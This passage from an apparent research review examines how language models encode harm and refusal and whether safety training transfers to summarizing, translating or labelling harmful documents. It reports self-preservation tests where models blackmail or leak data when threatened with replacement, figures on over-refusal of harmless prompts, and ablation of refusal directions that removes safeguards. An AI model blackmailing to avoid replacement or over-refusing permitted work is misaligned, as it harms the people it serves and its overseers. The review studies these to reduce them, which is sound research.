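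The author scored the sentences along a refusal direction in nine models, ranging from one with 82 million parameters to Llama 3.1 8B. Whether a sentence was a command or a statement affected its score much more than its content did. Partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor explains after setting aside the other factors, averaged 0.638 for grammatical form and 0.083 for content. In 77% of the sets, the neutral version scored higher than the harmful one.

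This result may not apply to the directions in the other studies, because this direction was built differently. It came from 15 pairs of short phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course", and not from prompts that a model refuses or answers. A direction that separates two styles of reply could easily respond to the style of a sentence. If the result did apply to the other directions, it would be a serious problem for those studies, because standard safety benchmarks consist largely of commands.

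The author anticipated this objection and built a second direction from pairs of harmful and neutral commands. The value for form was still much larger, at 0.613 compared with 0.006 for content. However, the author combined the pairs using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. This method usually starts by subtracting the average, and the average difference between harmful and neutral commands is what a harmfulness direction should capture. Unless the author skipped this step, it would have removed much of that signal.

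The experiment also involved no steering, so it can't show that grammar affects refusal. It does identify grammar as a variable that most studies don't control. This matters for supplied material because a harmful document often consists of statements, and the only command in the prompt may be a harmless one to summarize it.

### What the accounts predict about summarizing

The predictions in this table are for a request to summarize a pasted document that explains how to do something dangerous. They are extrapolations, because the studies above examined other kinds of request.

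| Account | Harm signal | Refusal signal | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and refusal are separate (Zhao and colleagues) | Strong after reading the document | Can be weak | The model may summarize despite registering the harm |
| Harm can emerge during writing (Chua and colleagues) | Weak in the prompt, stronger in the summary | Too late to matter | The model summarizes |
| Refusal follows a narrow harm cue (Reblitz-Richardson, on Olmo) | Strong if the document contains the cue | Follows the cue | The model refuses to summarize, and also refuses harmless tasks such as labelling |
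| Unfamiliar inputs blur harm and harmlessness (Wang and colleagues) | Between harmful and harmless prompts | Weak | The model often summarizes |
| Grammatical form dominates (the forum experiment) | Little effect from the document's subject | Depends on how the text is phrased | Rewriting the document's statements as commands changes the result |

None of these studies measured both signals while a model summarized a harmful document. The closest evidence comes from the other tasks Maskey and colleagues tested. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, activations grouped mainly by task. For instance, refused translation requests sat among the translation requests the model carried out, rather than in a separate region with the refused harmful requests. Some of this grouping is expected, because every prompt for a given task began with the same words.

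The researchers then computed a direction for refusals of benign tasks, which only partly overlapped with the one for harmful requests. Ablating the general refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 20% and refusals of benign tasks from 55% to 25%. Steering separately for each task eliminated refusals of benign tasks, but Llama still refused 30% of harmful requests. This suggests that Llama's refusals depend on the combination of task and material rather than on one harm signal for all requests. The difference between the two kinds of refusal was much smaller in Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, so it may be another peculiarity of Meta's models.

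These tests mostly used short questions and instructions, such as "How do you synthesise chlorine gas at home?", so the models may have refused some of them because they resemble direct requests. Harmful documents might produce different activations.

Two other studies measured the effect of the task more directly, but neither tested summaries. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares how closely the activations for multiple-choice and open-ended questions align with the refusal direction. As its title indicates, making a model answer with a letter reduces refusal. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers removed some of a model's weights and tested separately whether it could write harmful text, detect it and explain why it was harmful. Some of the altered models refused almost everything that involved harmful content,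 including requests to detect it, so the researchers had to begin the answers themselves to test whether the models still had these abilities.

A direct test could use the design of Chu and colleagues' safety-check experiment. Researchers would ask a model to summarize harmful documents and matched harmless ones, and record both signals at the end of the document, at the end of the prompt and during the summary. They would need to put the task before the document in some prompts and after it in others, because the last token of the instruction belongs to whichever comes second. They could then repeat the test with an added instruction to check the text for harm first. If the check raised the harm signal, the model had not been assessing the text by default. If the harm signal was already strong and only the refusal signal rose, the model had recognized the harm but did not act on it until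 told to check.

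## Training changes meant to make refusal transfer

Different explanations for narrow refusal suggest different remedies. If safety data covers too few tasks, developers can add more. If models recognize harm but don't act on it, developers can train them to assess each request first. Developers can also score a model's answers instead of its decision to refuse, or teach it the reasons behind the rules. Each remedy also tests the explanation behind it. If the explanation is right, the remedy should improve behaviour on tasks left out of the training without making the model refuse more requests in general.

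### Adding tasks to the safety data

Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Task Defense*, followed up the earlier Llama 2 experiments by training models to refuse tasks on harmful documents. They collected 2,000 documents, averaging about 700 tokens, and had a safety-trained Llama 2 write a refusal for each. They mixed between 10 and 2,000 of these refusals into 20,000 ordinary instructions, then fine-tuned Llama 1 7B and Llama 2 7B on the mixture. They trained each model to refuse one task and tested it on four others with 100 harmful documents. The table gives the average compliance rate on the four untrained tasks.

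| Task in the refusal examples | Llama 1, 500 examples | Llama 1, 2,000 examples | Llama 2, 500 examples | Llama 2, 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize | 57.5% | 22.0% | 38.0% | 46.3% |
| Label the sentiment | 41.8% | 56.8% | 54.8% | 58.3% |
| Translate | 36.3% | 34.0% | 54.3% | 64.3% |
| Restore the capital letters | 49.3% | 41.3% | 59.5% | 65.3% |
| Write the next sentence | 34.5% | 33.5% | 62.3% | 59.0% |

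With only 10 refusal examples, every rate was at least 93%, so refusal clearly spread to untrained tasks. But it spread only partially, and more examples of the same task often didn't help. For four of the five training tasks, Llama 2 complied more often after 2,000 examples than after 500.

The team concludes that training on summarizing transfers best. That holds for Llama 2, but summarizing transferred worst for Llama 1 with 500 examples. The averages each cover a different set of four tasks, so they aren't strictly comparable.

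There is better evidence for training on a variety of tasks. In a second experiment, the team drew the refusal examples equally from the five tasks. With 500 examples, 100 of them about restoring capitals, Llama 2 restored the capitals in 30% of harmful documents, compared with 75% when all 500 were about restoring capitals. This agrees with the toy experiments, in which models generalized only after training on many different instructions. The team acknowledges that the mixed training still failed to block many harmful documents.

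After the mixed training with 500 examples, Llama 1 summarized only 29% of ordinary news articles, and with 1,000 examples only 9%. Llama 2 still summarized 96% and 97%, respectively. Much of the apparent transfer in Llama 1 was probably a general tendency to refuse, so the Llama 2 results are more trustworthy evidence.

Models may refuse harmless requests partly because those requests share phrases with the refusal examples used in training. To test this, *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* took harmless requests that resembled harmful training prompts and reworded them in three steps. Models refused less often as the wording moved further from the training prompts.

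*Cross-Task Defense* also counts every refusal on a harmful document as a success, including a refusal to label its sentiment. This training therefore teaches the material rule, under which a model refuses any task on dangerous material. A developer who wants models to label such documents but not translate them would need examples of both labeling them and refusing to translate them.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests in plain text can also reduce its harmful tool calls. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven small open models a tool for fetching web pages and asked them to use a particular page for a harmful purpose. They then fine-tuned models to refuse such requests in plain text. Three combinations of model and training recipe led to fewer harmful tool calls, though not zero, while the models kept using the tool for harmless requests. Each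 result comes from a single training run.

The harmless request in this study was to summarize the same page. Before the extra training, the models fetched the page for 95% to 100% of these requests. Refusal therefore transferred to a new form of output without preventing models from starting a summary. But the models decided whether to fetch the page before reading it, so the result doesn't show whether they would refuse to summarize a harmful text after reading it.

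### Assessing harm before answering

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) is an early version of the idea that models should reason about safety rules before they answer. OpenAI argues that ordinary safety training makes a model work out the rules from labelled examples, which is inefficient and leads to poorly placed boundaries. Its method instead teaches the rules directly, in four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without safety data.
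2. Add the relevant rules to each safety prompt, and have a model reason about them and answer.
3. Remove the rules from the prompts and train the model to reproduce the reasoning and answers, so that it has to recall the rules itself.
4. Use reinforcement learning, with a reward model that can see the rules, to improve the reasoning.

OpenAI reports that o1, trained this way, improved on earlier models' trade-off between resisting disguised requests and answering harmless ones, and that it generalized strongly to unfamiliar safety scenarios. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reaches a more cautious conclusion and attributes unsafe behaviour in such models to the base model they started from.

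In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, Kim and colleagues (2026) suggest why a model might need this training. The seven reasoning models they tested detected harmful requests almost perfectly but answered most of them anyway. They argue that training on mathematics and code teaches a model to understand a problem and then solve it, with no step in between for deciding whether to solve it.

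They added that step by training on 1,000 examples that each begin with a sentence about what the user wants, followed by a judgement of whether the request is harmful. If it is, the reasoning ends there; otherwise the model solves the problem. About 900 of the requests were harmful and 100 were harmless. The table shows results for two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The harmful-answer rate is an average over direct requests and several kinds of disguised requests.

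| Training | 7B: harmful answers | 7B: refusal of harmless prompts | 8B: harmful answers | 8B: refusal of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 82.2% | 0% | 83.5% | 0.4% |
| Refusals without reasoning | 6.8% | 29.2% | 10.6% | 18.8% |
| STAR-1 | 21.3% | 30.0% | 17.6% | 21.2% |
| Harm assessment, 1,000 examples | 14.3% | 31.6% | 4.8% | 14.0% |
| Harm assessment, 3,000 examples | 10.4% | 2.4% | 4.7% | 2.4% |

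Removing the assessment from the examples raised harmful answers to 31.5% on the 7B model and 15.6% on the 8B model. But with 1,000 examples, the 7B model did slightly better on both measures when it learned to refuse without reasoning. That training made it worse at mathematics and coding, which suggests that part of the benefit of assessing harm first is that it preserves other abilities.

Writing an assessment doesn't guarantee the model will act on it. When the team raised the number of harmless examples from 100 to 500, both models gave harmful answers about 73% of the time, even though the training examples still contained assessments. With no harmless examples, they refused about 84% of harmless prompts. The balance of the data therefore affected the results at least as much as the reasoning structure did.

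*InvThink* (Kim, Kim et al., 2025) trains a model to list the ways its answer could cause harm, analyse the consequences, and set limits on the answer before writing it. This method, which the paper calls inverse reasoning, is unrelated to inverse tasks. The model first imitates examples written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, then receives rewards for safe final answers.

InvThink's training transferred to areas that differ from its general safety data. On a benchmark of unethical requests in medicine, law and finance, judges rated the harmfulness of Qwen3 8B's answers at 3.12 on a scale from 1 to 5. Ordinary imitation and reward training lowered this to 1.62, and InvThink lowered it to 1.22. In simulated workplaces where the model could harm people to protect itself or its goals, InvThink reduced the rate of harmful actions from 7% to zero, compared with 2% after ordinary training.

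A control experiment in the paper casts doubt on the explanation for these gains. Kim and colleagues rewrote 23,063 training examples so that the reasoning listed positive goals instead of possible harms, then trained Qwen2.5 7B separately on the original and rewritten versions by imitation alone. Neither model gave harmful answers on a benchmark of direct requests, but both refused 98% of harmless prompts. Reasoning about harm made no measurable difference, and a model that refuses almost everything will get a perfect safety score regardless of its reasoning.

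The full method was less extreme. On XSTest, Qwen3 8B refused 92.7% of harmful prompts and 36.1% of harmless ones. With a penalty for unnecessary refusals, it refused 92.0% and 32.0%. Its ability to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, measured by $d'$ from signal detection theory, rose only from about 1.8 to 1.9.

*Think Before Refusal* (2025) found that models fine-tuned to reflect on safety refused fewer harmless prompts that sound harmful and stayed about as safe on harmful ones. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) found that models trained to reason from written guidelines resisted harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises better than models trained only to refuse.

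All these methods address the gap between recognizing harm and refusing, and there is good evidence that they narrow it for direct requests. For auxiliary tasks, the closest evidence is still Chu and colleagues' experiment, which prompted models to check a text before translating it. A summarizing test by In and colleagues used only 100 ordinary news articles, to check that the model could still summarize.

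### Scoring the answer instead of the request

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI developed *safe-completion training* because the wording of a request can mislead a model that learns to judge requests. It builds on deliberative alignment but gives the model three options instead of two. The model can answer in full, give general information without operational details, or refuse with a brief reason and suggest alternatives.

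The main change comes in reinforcement learning. One grader gives each answer a safety score $s$, from 0 for a severe violation of policy to 1 for full compliance with it. Another gives it a helpfulness score $h$, also from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high $h$ by doing what the user asked or by helping indirectly, for example with a safer alternative. The reward is

$$r = h \times s$$

Suppose the reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, and a user asks for technical details that have both legitimate and dangerous uses. A complete answer might score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0.1 for safety, for a reward of 0.09. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous figures might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. An answer with a safety score of zero earns nothing, however helpful it is,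 and a safe answer still has to be useful to earn much.

To isolate the effect of this change, the team trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe completions, and kept everything else the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. A reasoning model graded four answers to each prompt and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

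| Apparent intent of the prompt | Matched pair: effect on safety | Matched pair: effect on helpfulness | GPT-5 compared with o3: safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Little change | Small gain | Higher |
| Dual-use | Improved | Small gain | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | Little change | Gain of more than 1 point | 10 points higher |

The matched pair provides the stronger evidence. Its safety gain is on prompts whose intent is unclear, as the explanation predicts. Its large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is less impressive, because the grading scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score and safety advice a higher one. However, human reviewers also saw a difference. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal version in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared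 with 87% of the refusal version's.

The failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the matched pair, the safe-completion version did slightly worse on malicious requests for illicit help, though Yuan and colleagues say the extra failures were probably minor.

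This approach should suit auxiliary tasks because their outputs vary widely in how much harm they add. A correct topic label is safe and helpful however dangerous the document is, so it would get a high reward. A summary could also get one if it described the document's purpose and left out its quantities. Translation is harder to score. Both graders are given the user's prompt as well as the answer, so they could consider that a translation repeats what the user supplied, but only if the policy includes that instruction.

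Some of the 9,000 prompts may have asked for translations or summaries of harmful texts, but Yuan and colleagues report results by intent and category of harm, not by task. Chu and colleagues' results for GPT-5.2, a later model in the same series, don't show whether the training transfers to such tasks either, because OpenAI's rule on supplied material allows many of the outputs they flagged.

### Teaching reasons as well as examples

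A set of examples usually fits more than one rule. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining* that explanations can determine which rule a model learns. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that gave different reasons for liking certain cheeses, affordability for one copy and pro-American values for the other. They then trained both copies on identical chats about cheese. Afterwards, the first tended to prefer cheaper options in art and transport, and the second tended to endorse pro-American political positions.

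The team used the same method on a safety problem. In the test, a model working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company data. The training examples were ordinary single-turn conversations, so passing the test required considerable transfer.

| Training | Qwen2.5 32B: harmful actions | Qwen3 32B: harmful actions |
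|---|---|---|
| Before the added training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents explaining the rules, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The second row is based on the imitation stage of deliberative alignment, without its reinforcement learning. This simpler training caught up on Qwen3 when it used far more examples, so explanations may mainly reduce the number of examples a model needs.

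More detailed rules can also help. Li and colleagues compared a short list of rules with two longer versions, one that explained the rules and one that divided them into more specific ones. Both longer versions reduced harmful actions, but explanations were better at stopping models from twisting a rule to justify harm. On Qwen2.5, the rate of such twisting fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with more specific rules.

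Anthropic found a similar benefit in its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations much like the test. This reduced the rate of harmful actions, such as blackmail, only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%.

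The model was also trained on conversations in which it advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. Three million tokens of these worked about as well as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test, even though the conversations contain no tools and no threat to the model. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. In a final step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the failure rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

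Kutasov and colleagues also found that even superficial variety helped. Much of Anthropic's earlier safety training took place in plain chat. Adding more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools the model never needed made the model's behaviour as an agent improve faster. This is further evidence that refusal and other safe behaviour can become tied to the form of the training prompts.

*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes a model rewarded for traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. It did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations than a comparison model given the same amount of reinforcement learning. Training on health conversations alone also improved behaviour outside health. The experiment shows that rewarding good behaviour in one area can improve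 it in others, but it doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

These results make it plausible that teaching a model the reasons for refusing would help with auxiliary tasks, where the right answer often depends on a principle such as avoiding added harm. A model that understood why it should withhold instructions might also understand why a topic label is harmless. But deciding not to blackmail someone is very different from deciding whether to translate a document, so the benefit may not carry over.

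### Which tasks the tests covered

Only the oldest of these remedies faced a direct test on summarizing, translating and classifying harmful documents.

| Remedy | Harmful or risky cases in the tests |
|---|---|
| Refusals for several tasks (Fu, Xiao and colleagues) | Summarizing, translating, labelling sentiment, restoring capitals and continuing harmful documents |
| Refusals in plain text (Nawal and colleagues) | Direct requests that involve fetching a web page |
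| Deliberative alignment (OpenAI) | Disguised direct requests, among other safety tests |
| Harm assessment (In and colleagues) | Direct and disguised requests, some spread over several turns |
| Listing possible harms (Kim and colleagues) | Direct requests, professional ethics, agents in simulated workplaces and multiple-choice safety questions |
| Safe completions (Yuan and colleagues) | ChatGPT users' prompts, with no separate results by task |
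| Explaining the rules (Li and colleagues; Kutasov and colleagues) | Mainly agents that could cause harm to reach a goal |
| Rewarding beneficial traits (Jagadeesh and colleagues) | Deception, harmful advice, reward hacking and other broad evaluations |

HARC, which trains a model's internal signals for harm and refusal to rise together, was also tested on disguised direct requests. Of the tests used for the newer methods, InvThink's multiple-choice questions are the closest to a judging task. Qwen3 8B answered 89% of them correctly after the full training, compared with 76% before it and 85% after ordinary training. None of the results in the table measures refusal on an inverse task, such as working out how someone made a dangerous product.
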